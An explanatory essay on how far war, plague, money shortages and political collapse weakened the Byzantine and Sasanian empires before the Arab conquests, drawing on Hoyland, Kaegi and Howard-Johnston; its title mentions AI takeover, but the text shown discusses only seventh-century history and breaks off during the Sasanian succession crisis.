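# Byzantine and Sasanian weakness before the Arab conquests, and what it implies about AI takeover

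## What happened to the Byzantine and Sasanian empires between 602 and 651?

In 600, two empires divided the Near East. The Byzantine Empire was the eastern half of the Roman Empire, which had outlived the western half by more than a century. Its emperors ruled from Constantinople, today's Istanbul, and its people called themselves Romans. The Sasanian Empire is named after the dynasty that seized the Persian throne in 224 and governed Iraq and Iran from Ctesiphon, on the Tigris about twenty miles south of modern Baghdad. The two empires fought from 602 to 628, in the longest war between Rome and Persia, and made peace on the old borders. Less than six years after that peace, Arab armies began to win battles in Palestine. By 642 they held Syria and Egypt, and by 652 the Sasanian Empire no longer existed. Historians have long disputed how far the war explains the conquests.

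### Two empires and a desert frontier

Theophylact Simocatta, a Byzantine historian who finished his work in the 620s, called the empires "the two eyes of the world". According to *In God's Path* (Hoyland 2015), he saw them as keeping order among lesser peoples, including the desert Arabs, whom he considered fickle and in need of watching.

Byzantium's richest provinces were Egypt, whose grain fed Constantinople, and Syria, with its old inland cities and its ports. The Sasanian kings relied most on lowland Iraq, the irrigated plain of the Tigris and Euphrates, and their capital, Ctesiphon, stood in the middle of it. Syria and Iraq lie on opposite sides of the Syrian desert, and no natural barrier separates that desert from Arabia. Hoyland remarks that a traveller going north today from Saudi Arabia into Jordan sees no change in the scenery. Ctesiphon was close to the desert's edge, while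 Constantinople was far away, behind the mountains of Anatolia and the sea.

For most of the sixth century, both empires paid Arab dynasties, which historians call client kingdoms, to guard this frontier. The Ghassanids served Byzantium from southern Syria, and the Lakhmids served Persia from Hira in southern Iraq. Both arrangements broke down before the Arab conquests began. The emperor Maurice dismissed the Ghassanids in 582 and exiled their chief. The Lakhmid king became a Christian in 594, which made the Persian king Khosrow II suspicious of him once war with Byzantium looked likely. Khosrow had him poisoned and put a Persian official in his place. Around 610, at Dhu Qar in southern Iraq, tribes loyal to the Lakhmids beat tribes allied to the Persians. Hoyland thinks the battle was very minor, though later Arabs celebrated it as their first victory over Persia.

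### The war of 602–628

When rivals drove Khosrow II from the Sasanian throne in 590, the Byzantine emperor Maurice lent him troops to retake it, in exchange for territory in Armenia and northern Mesopotamia. In 602 Maurice, who was short of money and had already cut army pay, ordered his soldiers in the Balkans to live off the land through the winter. They mutinied, made an officer named Phocas emperor and killed Maurice. Khosrow then declared war on Byzantium, saying he was avenging Maurice, though the war also gave him a chance to recover the territory he had ceded.

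For several years the Persians advanced slowly, fortress by fortress, along the upper Tigris and in Armenia. The historian James Howard-Johnston has written the fullest modern narrative of the war, which Whately (2022) summarizes in the review *James Howard-Johnston, The Last Great War of Antiquity*. In Howard-Johnston's account, Phocas's position was reasonably good at first. Even when the governor of Byzantine Africa rebelled in 608, Phocas kept his troops on the frontier. The Persians broke through in 610, when the governor's son Heraclius took Constantinople, executed Phocas and turned on the forces still loyal to Phocas. While the Byzantines fought each other, Persian armies pushed into Syria and Anatolia.

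Over the next decade, the Persians took Syria, Jerusalem and Egypt from the Byzantines. Heraclius asked for peace, but Khosrow refused. Hoyland puts Syria under Persian control by 610, while other chronologies date the decisive Byzantine defeat, near Antioch, and the loss of Damascus to 613. In 614 the Persians stormed Jerusalem and carried off the relic that Christians venerated as the cross of Jesus. A year later a Persian army had reached Chalcedon, across the strait from Constantinople. According to one Armenian historian, Heraclius was ready to let Khosrow choose the next emperor, but Khosrow turned this down too. By 619 Khosrow's generals held Egypt, and Constantinople had stopped distributing free bread.

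Persian rule lasted about ten years in Egypt and somewhat longer in Syria. The Persians changed little about how the provinces were run, and the roughly 350 published Persian papyri from Egypt contain few signs of dissent, which Whately finds surprising after so many centuries of Roman government. This suggests that taxpayers in these provinces could tolerate a change of ruler, and many of them faced another within fifteen years.

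To pay for his recovery, Heraclius halved officials' salaries, issued a lighter silver coin and borrowed the churches' gold and silver plate. He also bought off the Avars, a nomadic people who dominated the Balkans, with 200,000 gold pieces. He spent the summer of 622 training his troops and won a first victory in Anatolia that autumn. From 624 he left the Persian garrisons in Syria and Egypt alone and attacked north-western Iran through Armenia and the Caucasus, destroying one of the great Zoroastrian fire temples there.

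Khosrow replied in 626 with an attack on Constantinople. The Avars, who had broken the peace, assaulted the land walls while a Persian army waited on the Asian shore. The Byzantine fleet held the strait between them, so the Persians, who were much better at sieges than the Avars, never got across. The Avars gave up the siege in August.

By then Heraclius had allied with the western Turks, whose confederation reached from the Black Sea deep into Central Asia. Together they besieged Tbilisi in 627, and that autumn Heraclius marched south into Iraq. Most of the Turks with him went home when winter came. He won a battle near the ruins of Nineveh on 12 December, plundered Khosrow's palace at Dastagird and advanced towards Ctesiphon, but could not attack it. In late February 628 Persian nobles and officers overthrew Khosrow and soon killed him. Hoyland holds that Heraclius could not have beaten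 the Persians without the Turks.

Khosrow's son made peace and agreed to give back every province, which restored the frontier of 602. The handover took time because Shahrbaraz, the Persian commander in the west, was reluctant to give up his conquests, and Heraclius did not bring the relic of the cross back to Jerusalem until March 630. The Byzantines had therefore regained Syria only very recently when the Arab armies came.

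Several rulers, meanwhile, held the Persian throne before Khosrow's grandson Yazdegerd III secured it in 632 or 633. The Turks were the first outsiders to try to take advantage in those years. In 629 one of their khagans, or supreme chiefs, invaded the Caucasus, and his men ambushed and massacred a force of 10,000 that Shahrbaraz had sent against them. Hoyland thinks they looked likely to conquer Persia. But the khagan then died in a power struggle that broke up the Turkish confederation, which left other invaders to exploit Persia's weakness.

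### From Muhammad's death to Yazdegerd's

Muhammad, the prophet of Islam, founded a community at Medina in western Arabia in 622. By 630 he had brought Mecca and the town of Ta'if into it, and that year he led an expedition north to the edge of Byzantine territory. He died in June 632. His first successor, or caliph, Abu Bakr (632–634), brought more of Arabia under Medina's control. Under the second caliph, Umar (634–644), Medina's armies took Syria, Iraq and Egypt.

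Arab raids had begun well before this. A band of Arabs plundered parts of Syria in 610, and in 614 monks in the Judaean desert stayed away from their monasteries for fear of other Arab raiders. By about 630, the tribes of north-eastern Arabia were probing the border of Persian-ruled Iraq without orders from Medina. The outline below gives Hoyland's dates for the larger war.

| Date | Syria and Egypt | Iraq and Iran |
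|---|---|---|
| 634 | Clash near Gaza (4 February); battle of Ajnadayn (July); surrender of Bostra | Continued raids on the frontier |
| 636 | Battle of Yarmouk | Large-scale invasion; siege of Ctesiphon through the winter |
| 637 | Surrender of Homs | Persian counter-offensive |
| 638 | Surrender of Jerusalem | Battle of Qadisiyya (6 January) |
| 639–640 | Surrender of Edessa and its neighbours in northern Mesopotamia | Capture of Ctesiphon |
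| 640–642 | Conquest of Egypt; death of Heraclius (February 641); fall of Caesarea (May 641) | Battle of Nihawand (642) |
| 646 | Brief Byzantine recapture of Alexandria | – |
| 651–652 | – | Death of Yazdegerd III, the last Sasanian king |

Several of these dates are disputed. Many histories put Qadisiyya in 636 or 637. On Hoyland's date, the battle came nearly ten years after the peace with Byzantium, when Yazdegerd had been king for about five years. The dispute matters because a later battle would mean the Sasanian state had more time to recover, which makes it harder to blame the defeat on the war alone. Yarmouk came eight years after the peace, but only about six years after the Byzantines had regained full control of their provinces.

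Hoyland also objects to the common description of the conquests as miraculously fast. He grants that the Arabs advanced much faster than a settled power such as Rome, but armies with a high proportion of nomads have often done so, and the Mongols later conquered more territory in seventy years. His own narrative of the conquests continues into the 740s and includes the setbacks.

### What the evidence consists of

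No Arabic history of the conquests survives from the century in which they happened. The oldest surviving Arabic chronicle is by Khalifa ibn Khayyat, who died in 854. Al-Baladhuri, who arranged the conquests by region, died around 892, and al-Tabari finished his *History of the Prophets and Kings* in 915. These men worked from older reports and often named the people who had passed them down, but any of those people could have reworded a report or made it up. They also had a motive, because Muslim scholars had come to treat the conduct of Muhammad and his companions as a model for law and morals. As a result, later disputes shaped stories about the 630s.

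Later historians wanted a tidy sequence in which Abu Bakr put down a revolt of the Arabian tribes in year 11 of the Muslim calendar and the conquests began in year 12. But in describing the first raids on Iraq, they name Persian rulers who reigned between 628 and 632, before the conquests supposedly began. Hoyland concludes that the raids started earlier than this sequence allows and that their leaders initially had nothing to do with Medina.

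Earlier writers exist, but they are few and mostly Christian clergy:

- An Armenian historian whom scholars call Sebeos, or pseudo-Sebeos because the bishop of that name probably did not write the book, carried his account to the mid-650s and added late news from 661. He is the mainstay for the Persian campaigns.
- The *Khuzistan Chronicle*, a short anonymous work in Syriac (the written Aramaic of Near Eastern Christians) from south-western Iran, runs from about 590 to 652.
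- Theophanes, a Byzantine monk who died in 817, wrote in Greek and is nearly as late as the Arabic historians. His value lies in what he copied. Two other chroniclers share a large amount of material with him for the years after 630, and both of them name its source as Theophilus of Edessa, an astrologer at the caliphs' court who died in 785. Theophilus's own book has perished.
- For Egypt there is John of Nikiu, a bishop who probably wrote in Coptic. His chronicle survives only in an Ethiopic translation, made in 1602 from an Arabic one.

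Hoyland prefers early texts to late ones, whatever the author's religion. Among other scholars, some accept most of the Arabic tradition unless something disproves it, and others reject most of it unless something confirms it. Historians usually have nothing to check the tradition against, but there are exceptions. For example, the terms of a treaty with the Nubians that Ibn Abd al-Hakam recorded in ninth-century Egypt agree with a surviving letter of 758.

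These chroniclers had little interest in how armies worked. The Greek tradition of writing about war and politics, which began with Thucydides, ended with Theophylact, and later writers wrote to show the hand of God. They give no reliable account of weapons, tactics or the layout of a battlefield, and their troop figures are erratic. Hoyland advises readers to treat 5,000 to 10,000 men as a very substantial army for the period and 30,000 to 40,000 as close to the most that anyone could feed. So nobody can measure how short of soldiers an empire was by comparing the chroniclers' figures from before and after the war. Historians have to rely on coins, papyri and excavated sites for much of that argument, and these do not always agree. Whately notes that coins are good evidence of disruption during the Persian invasion of the Byzantine lands, but archaeologists have had trouble finding a general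 decline.

### The exhaustion thesis

The exhaustion thesis is the claim that the Arab conquests succeeded because war, plague and lack of money had worn out both empires. Most modern accounts treat exhaustion as part of the explanation. Supporters of the thesis cite four kinds of weakness.

A quarter-century of fighting had killed many soldiers, ruined fortifications and weakened the empires' control of the provinces between them, so neither could easily replace a lost field army (a mobile force able to fight a major battle, unlike garrisons and local militia). Political instability mainly affected Persia, where the monarchy went through years of murder and civil war after Khosrow's fall. Bubonic plague reached the Mediterranean in about 541 and kept returning until about 750, in what historians call the first plague pandemic, and each outbreak may have left the empires with fewer recruits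 and taxpayers. The governments had also spent their reserves on the war and struggled to pay their own troops, let alone the Arab tribes who watched the desert roads.

Some of these problems were older than others. Plague had been present for sixty years when the war began, and both empires still fought for another twenty-six, so plague alone cannot explain why the collapse came in the 630s. The war losses, the empty treasuries and the Persian succession crisis were recent, and a state might hope to recover from them. If these recent problems were decisive, the Arabs attacked during a window of weakness, a limited period in which a state is much easier to conquer than it was before or would be after recovery. Hoyland writes that observers in 628 assumed such old and powerful states had the means to reassert themselves.

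Hoyland complains that historians have often argued that the empires were exhausted but "never actually documented" it. Yet he relies on the claim himself, writing that the long conflict depleted both empires and exposed them to attack, and that defeat and civil war fatally weakened the Persian response. According to Whately's summary, Howard-Johnston, who has studied the war for decades, concludes that Byzantium was less worn out than scholars tend to suppose, and that Persia was in a more precarious state.

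Byzantium lost its richest provinces but survived for another eight centuries, while the Sasanian Empire fell within a generation of the peace. Persia's defeat in the war may explain some of the difference. Hoyland emphasizes geography, since the Arabs could reach Ctesiphon from the desert, whereas Constantinople was distant, very strongly walled, and the centre of an empire that the Mediterranean held together.

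## How weak was the Byzantine Empire when the Arab armies arrived?

Byzantium won the war of 602–628, and by 630 it had regained its old frontier and its emperor was at the height of his prestige. In 634 it may still have been short of money or soldiers, or may not yet have regained control of provinces that Persia had occupied for a decade or more. Any of these weaknesses could have existed without the others, and the evidence for them varies a good deal in quality. Walter Kaegi's *Byzantium and the Early Islamic Conquests* (1992) examines all three and is unusual in drawing on both Greek and Arabic texts.

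### Money

According to *The Organisation and Support of an Expeditionary Force* (Haldon 1997), armies were one of the heaviest burdens on Byzantine finances, but very little direct evidence from the seventh century or later shows how the state supported them. Historians have to infer the outline of the system from older Roman practice, which Kaegi thinks was still working in the early 630s, though under strain. Soldiers received coin, rations of grain, oil, wine, vinegar and meat, and fodder for their animals. The praetorian prefecture, the department responsible for supply, decided what a force needed, and city and provincial officials had to find it. These officials often paid cash in place of the rations, or turned taxes assessed in gold into compulsory purchases of goods. The large landowners who held local office probably profited from the conversion. A province therefore had to pay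 gold towards the army and also feed any troops nearby.

Egypt mattered most because its tax revenue, harvests and population were all well above those of Syria, Palestine and upper Mesopotamia. Without the treasury's accounts, we have to use population as a rough measure of what the empire lost. Kaegi repeats estimates from a 1978 atlas of population history, which put the empire at close to 17 million people in 600, with 5 million in Anatolia, 3 million in Egypt, 2 million in the Balkans, and 1.9 million in Syria and Palestine. He considers the last figure low and warns that none of the estimates is rigorous. If they are right, Persia occupied provinces holding almost three in ten of the emperor's subjects. Another four in ten lived in Anatolia and the Balkans, where Persian armies, Avars and Slavs were raiding, so the government cannot have collected normal taxes there either.

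This went on for a decade or more. Besides halving salaries, borrowing church plate and ending the free bread, Heraclius issued the hexagram, a silver coin of about six grams. The John Max Wulfing Collection at Washington University in St. Louis dates its several hexagrams to 615–638, and three of them weigh 5.13, 6.17 and 6.34 grams. Another hexagram, listed on the coin site WildWinds, has the Latin prayer *Deus adiuta Romanis* ("May God help the Romans") on the back, a rare inscription for a Roman or Byzantine coin. The mint had visibly struck it over an older design.

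The government also melted down bronze monuments in the capital. An eighth-century guide to Constantinople has a story about a bronze ox that was melted down, and Kaegi connects it with the imperial guards who were paying recruits to join the army in the 620s. Other Byzantinists dispute his reading.

These measures all date from the war years, but the exhaustion thesis holds only if the shortage continued after the victory. Some evidence suggests that it did. The miracle stories of St Anastasius, a Persian convert whom Khosrow had put to death, were written down soon after 631. In one of them, Byzantine officials at Ctesiphon refuse to pay some army waggoners the ten silver coins they were due. The men had to travel to Constantinople, where, according to the story, the saint helped them get paid in full. Kaegi acknowledges that the coins may have been a share of captured Persian silver rather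 than regular pay. John of Nikiu, an Egyptian bishop, records resentment at the cost of soldiers in Egypt. Heraclius also appointed his treasurer, Theodore Trithourios, as a commander in Syria. Kaegi thinks this was meant to assure the troops that they would be paid, although a sixth-century emperor had also put a treasurer in command of an army.

Kaegi infers from cases like these that the government cut military spending sharply across the whole empire after 628. A few episodes are not much evidence for so broad a claim, and there is also evidence against it. Heraclius repaid the churches he had borrowed from and spent freely on rebuilding Jerusalem. Arabic historians never describe him as short of money or men, and al-Azdi says he spent 100,000 gold pieces on troops. Kaegi thinks these writers exaggerated wildly. They had a reason to, since a rich and powerful enemy made the Muslim victory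 look more like God's work. But their accounts agree with the Christian evidence that Heraclius could still raise armies in the 630s.

The treasury could probably meet only some of its obligations and had to choose among them. Heraclius paid the churches and, with difficulty, his regular soldiers. Officials tried to save money on waggoners and desert guards, who had less influence at court.

### Soldiers

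No muster roll survives for the army of the 630s. Most estimates start from the sixth-century historian Agathias, who guessed that the army of the emperor Justinian (527–565) had 150,000 men. Kaegi supposes that the army was up to a third smaller after the Persian war. He doubts that it shrank further, because it still had so much territory to hold. His figures below are for about 630 and exclude the Arab allies.

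| Where the troops were | Estimated strength | How many could fight the Arabs |
|---|---|---|
| Constantinople (the best mobile troops) | 10,000–20,000 | Most, after a journey of several months |
| Egypt | 25,000, mostly mediocre | A few thousand, widely scattered |
| Africa | 5,000–10,000 | None, because of Berber raids |
| Italy | 5,000–10,000 | None |
| Thrace | 20,000 on paper | 8,000–10,000 or fewer |
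| Armenia and the Caucasus | 12,000 on paper | 5,000–8,000 or fewer |
| Syria, Palestine and upper Mesopotamia | 20,000 on paper | About 10,000 in Syria and Palestine, most of them in the north |

Kaegi estimates that the Byzantine army had between 98,000 and 130,000 soldiers in total, and says that even the lower figure may be too high. At most 50,000 of them could have been used against the Arabs in any capacity. Some of those were needed for garrisons and supply lines, which left 20,000 to 30,000 regular soldiers, and Kaegi doubts that the government could concentrate many more than 20,000 in one field army. He adds that lack of money may have forced deeper cuts, but calls this "very conjectural".

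Hoyland considers 20,000 men a very big army for the period. So on these estimates Byzantium could still field a serious force, but it had difficulty assembling one quickly or raising another afterwards. New recruits took time, money and a great deal of training.

The troops were also in the wrong place. The best of them were at Constantinople, more than 1,600 kilometres from the districts the Arabs raided first. Infantry could cover 25 to 30 kilometres a day, so the march would have taken about two months without rest days, and both men and animals would have needed to recover before they fought. The larger garrisons in the east were in northern Syria and Mesopotamia, facing Persia. Antioch may have had up to 1,500 men. Kaegi suggests 200 or 300 mobile troops for Caesarea, the main base in Palestine, and 100 or 200 for each of the posts around the Dead Sea and the Jordan valley. Many of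 those men probably had a second occupation.

One early battle fits this picture. When Arabs attacked the country around Gaza in early 634, the commander Sergius rode from Caesarea with about 300 men and was defeated and killed at Dathin on 4 February. But Kaegi may well have had this battle in mind when he estimated the garrison, in which case it is not independent evidence for his estimate.

The defences were thin partly for reasons that predated the war. Byzantium had been giving up its old chain of desert forts since well before 600. It relied instead on small local forces and Arab allies to deal with raids, and kept its large armies far to the rear. This system suited the enemies it knew. The army had also long been cautious. When the Persians invaded Syria in 540, Procopius complained that Roman officers and men stayed inside their strongholds and let the enemy pass. The *Strategikon*,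 a military manual of about 600, advises generals to avoid pitched battles and to wear the enemy down by delay and trickery. The law also forbade private citizens to own weapons, so the towns had no tradition of arming themselves. These practices would have hampered the defence of Palestine even without the war of 602–628.

### Four and a half years to restore control

Persian troops stayed in the provinces until July 629, when Heraclius and Shahrbaraz met at Arabissos, in eastern Anatolia, and settled the terms of the Persian withdrawal. Areopolis, east of the Dead Sea, was the first town in the region to surrender to the Muslims for good, probably in late 633 or early 634. Heraclius therefore had about four and a half years, and four harvests to tax, to restore garrisons, officials and frontier patrols. He spent much of that time in the region and was still overseeing the evacuation and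 the new border after 631.

Heraclius had hardly begun to restore Byzantine control in the districts east of the Jordan and the Dead Sea. At Mayfa'a, a Christian stronghold in what is now Jordan, zealots killed an early convert to Islam in about 628, when, by Kaegi's account, neither empire had regular troops there. In September 629 a Byzantine force beat a Muslim expedition at Mu'ta, a little further south, but most of the men Arabic historians name on the Byzantine side were leaders of local Arab tribes. The following year, more than three years before the Arab invasion, the people of Ayla (modern Aqaba), Jarba and Adhruh and the headman of Ma'an made their own treaties with Muhammad. All four places had been Byzantine territory before the war with Persia. Kaegi thinks that Heraclius may have sent soldiers to the area in 629 and 630 to protect his procession to Jerusalem, and that few or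 none were left by 634.

Elsewhere the restoration had gone further. A paymaster of the old Roman type was working in Palestine in about 631. At about the same time, an Arab chief protected travellers bringing the body of St Anastasius home across the desert from Iraq to Palmyra, which implies that the government had at least one friendly chief on that route. Byzantium even seems to have kept small detachments at Hit and Takrit, inside Persian territory. Provincial names and offices from before the occupation came back into use.

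Historians used to emphasize religious disloyalty. Many Christians in Syria and Egypt were Monophysites, who rejected the official doctrine on the human and divine natures of Christ, and Heraclius was pressing them to accept a compromise. Kaegi finds no evidence that they worked against the empire between 600 and 638, though he warns that the lack of evidence in the texts proves little. He considers Jews and Samaritans the most disaffected groups, but both were small and their members did not all take the same side. In one miracle story, a Samaritan poisons a Byzantine soldier, while a later chronicle reports that 5,000 Samaritans fought for Byzantium near Gaza. That number is hard to believe because Sergius had only 300 soldiers of his own.

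Towns in Syria surrendered readily in the 630s, but many had also come to terms with the Persians in the sixth century, when the empire was much stronger. Towns usually did this when they had no army nearby, so the surrenders of the 630s do not show that the Persian occupation in between had changed anyone's loyalties.

Kaegi concludes that the Arabs caught the empire halfway through a reconstruction, not in a "static and gravely weakened" state. He thinks Heraclius might have completed the work with more time. Kaegi's account still implies that the empire was temporarily weak, but it is a narrower claim than the exhaustion thesis. The empire would have been vulnerable in these provinces because its officials and garrisons had only just returned, regardless of its finances.

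### The Arab allies and the unpaid guards

Arab allies were essential to any defence of Syria. Kaegi estimates that they may have outnumbered the regular and garrison troops there by two to five to one. They also knew the ground and how the invaders fought. Many accounts of the conquest therefore begin with the fall of the Ghassanids.

When Maurice exiled the Ghassanids' chief, al-Mundhir, he also stopped the payments to them. The Ghassanids then raided widely in Syria and threatened to take Bostra, a provincial capital. The raids showed that cutting off the Ghassanids was dangerous, but Heraclius may never have learned of them, because only Monophysite historians wrote about them. Theophylact, whose history the court would have read, left them out.

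But the quarrel happened more than fifty years before the Arab invasion, and it did not last. Drawing on al-Tabari, al-Baladhuri and others, Kaegi describes the Ghassanids and their king, Jabala ibn al-Ayham, as the foremost of Byzantium's Arab allies in the early 630s. We don't know what terms they served on or how many men they had. Byzantium had also spread its risk by making agreements with other tribes, and south of the Yarmouk river it probably depended on those tribes more than on the Ghassanids. The client system of the 630s was therefore probably looser and much younger than the old one, but it existed, so the break-up of the 580s cannot by itself explain the collapse.

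The best-known story of Byzantine stinginess concerns some of these other Arabs. According to Theophanes, the emperor made small payments to certain Arabs for guarding the mouth of the desert. When a eunuch came to pay the soldiers, these Arabs came for their share as usual. He drove them away, saying that "the ruler scarcely pays the soldiers, how much less these dogs". The Arabs then went to their fellow tribesmen and led them to the rich country around Gaza.

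There are good reasons to take the core of this story seriously. The story of the waggoners, which comes from contemporaries in a separate tradition, has Byzantine officials behaving in much the same way. Theophanes also writes that the attackers captured a place called "Heran", which Kaegi identifies as the Arabic word *hira*, an encampment, meaning the guards' own former post. A Greek monk inventing a moral tale would be unlikely to add a foreign word that he mistook for a place name, so Theophanes was probably copying from someone who had used a Syriac or Arabic account.

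The eunuch's speech is doubtful. He has no name, nobody explains who overheard him, and chroniclers liked to trace a catastrophe to one arrogant remark. The eighth-century writer Nicephorus instead blames the attack on Sergius, who had persuaded Heraclius to stop the Arabs from taking thirty pounds of gold a year in trading profits out of the empire. In revenge, the Arabs supposedly suffocated him inside a drying camel's stomach. The *Teaching of Jacob*, a Christian tract written soon after 634, confirms that Sergius died and that the news caused a sensation, but it does not confirm the reason for the attack.

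Kaegi thinks both grievances may be real, and that both arose from the restoration of Byzantine rule. Under Persian occupation, Arabs had grown used to trading in Palestine with little or no tax. When Byzantine officials returned, they tried both to tighten control of the frontier and to spend less on it. The subsidy can have been only a few years old, since Byzantium had regained the area only in about 629.

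The sums were modest. At the standard rate of 72 gold coins to the pound, thirty pounds was 2,160 coins, while Heraclius had once paid the Avars 200,000 to keep the peace. The size of the guards' subsidy is unknown, but Theophanes calls it small. The government was repaying its debts to the churches, so it could probably have found the money. The episode is therefore better evidence of bad judgement under financial pressure than of an empty treasury. It also explains only part of the invasion, because the Muslims had already taken Areopolis and fought a skirmish south of the Dead Sea before anyone attacked Gaza.

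### Damage on the ground

The Persians did their worst damage in Anatolia, where Kaegi considers the devastation certain. In Syria and Palestine, many places negotiated a surrender and survived intact. The main exception was Jerusalem, where archaeologists have found a mass grave beside the Mamilla pool that historians connect with the storming of the city. The Persians also seem to have destroyed buildings and orchards at Adhri'at, on the road south from Damascus, perhaps because the town had resisted.

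Church floors are among the best evidence of conditions in the Byzantine provinces before the Arab conquests. Christians in present-day Jordan and Lebanon laid mosaics dated to the 620s, when the region was under Sasanian rule. Somebody had the money to commission them and expected to keep using the churches. Inscriptions also record repairs to fortifications at Gaza, sometime between 614 and 635, and to a tower at Baalbek in about 635. Private citizens often paid for such work, which could mean that the state was short of funds, but they had also done so in the sixth century.

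Coins are less useful for judging how badly the provinces had suffered. A gap in the coin record may simply mean that soldiers stopped bringing in pay or that people buried their savings. It does not measure how much a village could grow or how much tax it could pay.

Byzantium lost Syria and Egypt but kept Anatolia, which had suffered the most physical damage of the three. It is therefore difficult to argue that the Arabs won Syria because the Persians had ruined it. Damage in Anatolia may still have weakened Syria's defence by reducing the taxes that could have paid for it.

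### Howard-Johnston's case against exhaustion

Howard-Johnston goes further than Kaegi. According to Montiveo's review (*The Last Great War of Antiquity, James Howard-Johnson*), he argues at the end of *The Last Great War of Antiquity* (2021) that both empires emerged from the war with large veteran armies and intact economies. He considers the defeats "largely attributable to the strength and sagacity" of the Arabs. In the occupied provinces, he finds "no perceptible change in the tempo of life" caused by the Persians, because high politics and distant campaigns rarely touched ordinary people.

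The mosaics and the surviving papyri from Egypt support him on that last point. Farms and towns that had kept working could start paying taxes to Constantinople as soon as the Persians left. But during the occupation, the taxes from Syria's healthy countryside went to Khosrow instead of Heraclius. The provinces could therefore be in fairly good condition in 630 while the central government was still short of cash after ten years or more without their taxes.

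Howard-Johnston's argument about the army has a similar difficulty. Heraclius certainly had experienced troops in 628, after six years of campaigning, but Kaegi believes that he demobilised many of them in 629 and 630. The army could therefore have been strong at the peace and thin four years later. Evidence for the soldiers of this war is scarce, and any estimate of the army's strength in 633 requires conjecture. Howard-Johnston has to infer some troop movements from the opening of temporary mints, and he leaves open what became of the garrisons that Persia displaced and where the new units came from after the victory. In *Heraclius, Solid and Liquid*, Montinaro (2023) admires the book but observes that it is mainly concerned with the order of events, and that Howard-Johnston believes a historian must be ready to conjecture.

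Montiveo calls Howard-Johnston's verdict on the Arabs "a lazy conclusion" after such thorough work, and complains that he dismisses reports of Heraclius's mental decline in the 630s. Kaegi, though, agrees with Howard-Johnston about Heraclius. He thinks it wrong to suppose that illness had decisively incapacitated the emperor, who was in his mid-fifties at the start of the decade and still energetic.

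Shortage of money is Byzantium's best-attested weakness, because several independent sources from the time record it, including both coins and texts. Its severity after 630 is uncertain. There is little evidence for a shortage of soldiers except modern estimates, which are based partly on the size of the territory and partly on the same few battles they are meant to explain. The Persian withdrawal is fairly securely dated, so nobody doubts that Byzantium had little time to restore control, and the consequences are clear east of the Jordan. Incomplete control therefore explains the first Arab successes better than poverty does.

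The short time the Byzantines had to recover explains their later losses less well. Egypt had been back in Byzantine hands for about ten years when the Arabs invaded at the end of 639, and it fell within three years. Kaegi argues that nobody could have held Egypt for long after Syria and Palestine were lost, because the Arabs then cut it off by land from the rest of the empire. If he is right, Egypt's extra years of recovery made little difference, and its fate depended on the fighting in Syria.

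## Why did the Sasanian monarchy break down after Khosrow II?

After the war, the Sasanian Empire still had Iraq, Iran and a large army in the west, but it lacked a stable government. Khosrow II was murdered after a reign of thirty-seven years. Shahbazi (2004), in *HORMOZD V*, counts nearly a dozen rulers who came to the throne in the turbulent years that followed and soon died violently.

### The coup of February 628

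Rezakhani's *The End of Sasanian Rule* dates the coup to 23–24 February and Khosrow's death to the 27th or 28th. Most chroniclers say that Khosrow's eldest son, Shiroe, led the coup and then took the throne as Kavad II. According to Theophanes, Khosrow meant to leave the throne to Mardanshah, a younger son by his favourite wife, Shirin, which gave Shiroe a motive. Heraclius's report to Constantinople instead names a general, Gourdunaspa, as the coup's leader. Syriac writers and al-Tabari give a central role to Shamta, whose father Yazdin had been a powerful Christian official at Khosrow's court.

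In *The Victory of Turan and the Fall of Ērānšahr*, a master's thesis that compares these accounts, Melvin (2023) suspects that Christian writers exaggerated Shamta's part because he was a Christian, and that al-Tabari copied one of them. The historian Parvaneh Pourshariati adds several great families to the plot, including the Ispahbudhan of north-western Iran, the lords of Nimruz in the south-east and the Armenian Bagratuni. The Bagratuni's involvement is doubtful, since pseudo-Sebeos took a close interest in that family and does not say they were involved. Whoever led the plot, it succeeded within days, and Khosrow seems to have had few defenders.

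Al-Tabari records that the new government accused Khosrow of mistreating his nobles and prisoners, extorting taxes, and keeping soldiers away from their wives and children for years. It also accused him of carrying off the cross from Jerusalem, an odd complaint for Zoroastrian nobles that probably comes from a Christian source. Melvin doubts that war-weariness alone explains the coup, because the soldiers were also away from home in the twenty-fourth year of the war, two years before the coup, and he thinks the Turks made the difference.

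Persian nobles believed that their king had a sacred duty to defend Iran against Turan, the north-eastern enemy in their myths, and that a king who lost to Turan lost his claim to rule. They identified the Turks with Turan. In 626 a Turkish army invaded the Caucasus. According to a source from about 682, the khagan then sent Khosrow an ultimatum in which he called himself king of kings and Khosrow a mere governor of Iraq.

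This would explain why nobles from such different regions acted together. But we have no record from the time of what the plotters thought of the Turks, and pseudo-Sebeos does not mention the Turks. Heraclius had just plundered the king's own palace and Kavad was about to lose his inheritance, which may have been reason enough to act.

### The rulers from Kavad II to Yazdegerd III

Many of the dates in this table are approximate, and some reigns overlapped because rivals held different regions.

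| Ruler | Reign | Main backers | End of the reign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kavad II, son of Khosrow II | February–September 628 | The plotters of 628 | Died of plague |
| Ardashir III, Kavad's son, aged seven | September 628–April 630 | Court officials | Killed by Shahrbaraz |
| Shahrbaraz, a general | April–June 630 | His own army | Murdered by Persian nobles |
| Boran, daughter of Khosrow II | 630–631, perhaps with a break | The nobles who had killed Shahrbaraz | Strangled, reportedly by a general |
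| Azarmidokht, her sister | Some months in 630 or 631 | A faction of Persian nobles | Blinded and killed by Rostam |
| Hormozd V, grandson of Khosrow II | About 630–632 | Shahrbaraz's old troops at Nisibis | Probably defeated by Yazdegerd's supporters |
| Khosrow III, descent disputed | About 630–632 | A faction in the south-west | Unknown |
| Khosrow IV, said to be a son of Khosrow II | About 631–632 | Zaduya, a court official | Lost Ctesiphon to a revolt |
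| Yazdegerd III, grandson of Khosrow II | 632–651 | Nobles at Istakhr in Fars | Murdered while in flight |

Kavad did the most lasting damage. He had his brothers killed, seventeen of them by al-Tabari's count, to protect himself, then died after about seven months on the throne, leaving a child as his heir. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *ARDAŠĪR III*, the nobles made the royal table-master regent, and having a Byzantine mother probably weakened the boy's position.

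Shahrbaraz, still in command in the west, would not accept this arrangement. Pseudo-Sebeos says that Heraclius encouraged him to take the throne. Shahrbaraz marched on Ctesiphon and killed Ardashir. This happened no earlier than June 629, because many coins survive from Ardashir's second year, which began that month with the new Persian regnal year. Some reference works wrongly date the killing to April.

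Shahrbaraz, who was not a Sasanian, argued that Persia had to get rid of the dynasty to deal with the Turks, according to the same source that reports the khagan's ultimatum. But the Turks destroyed the army he sent against them, and he held the throne for only about forty days.

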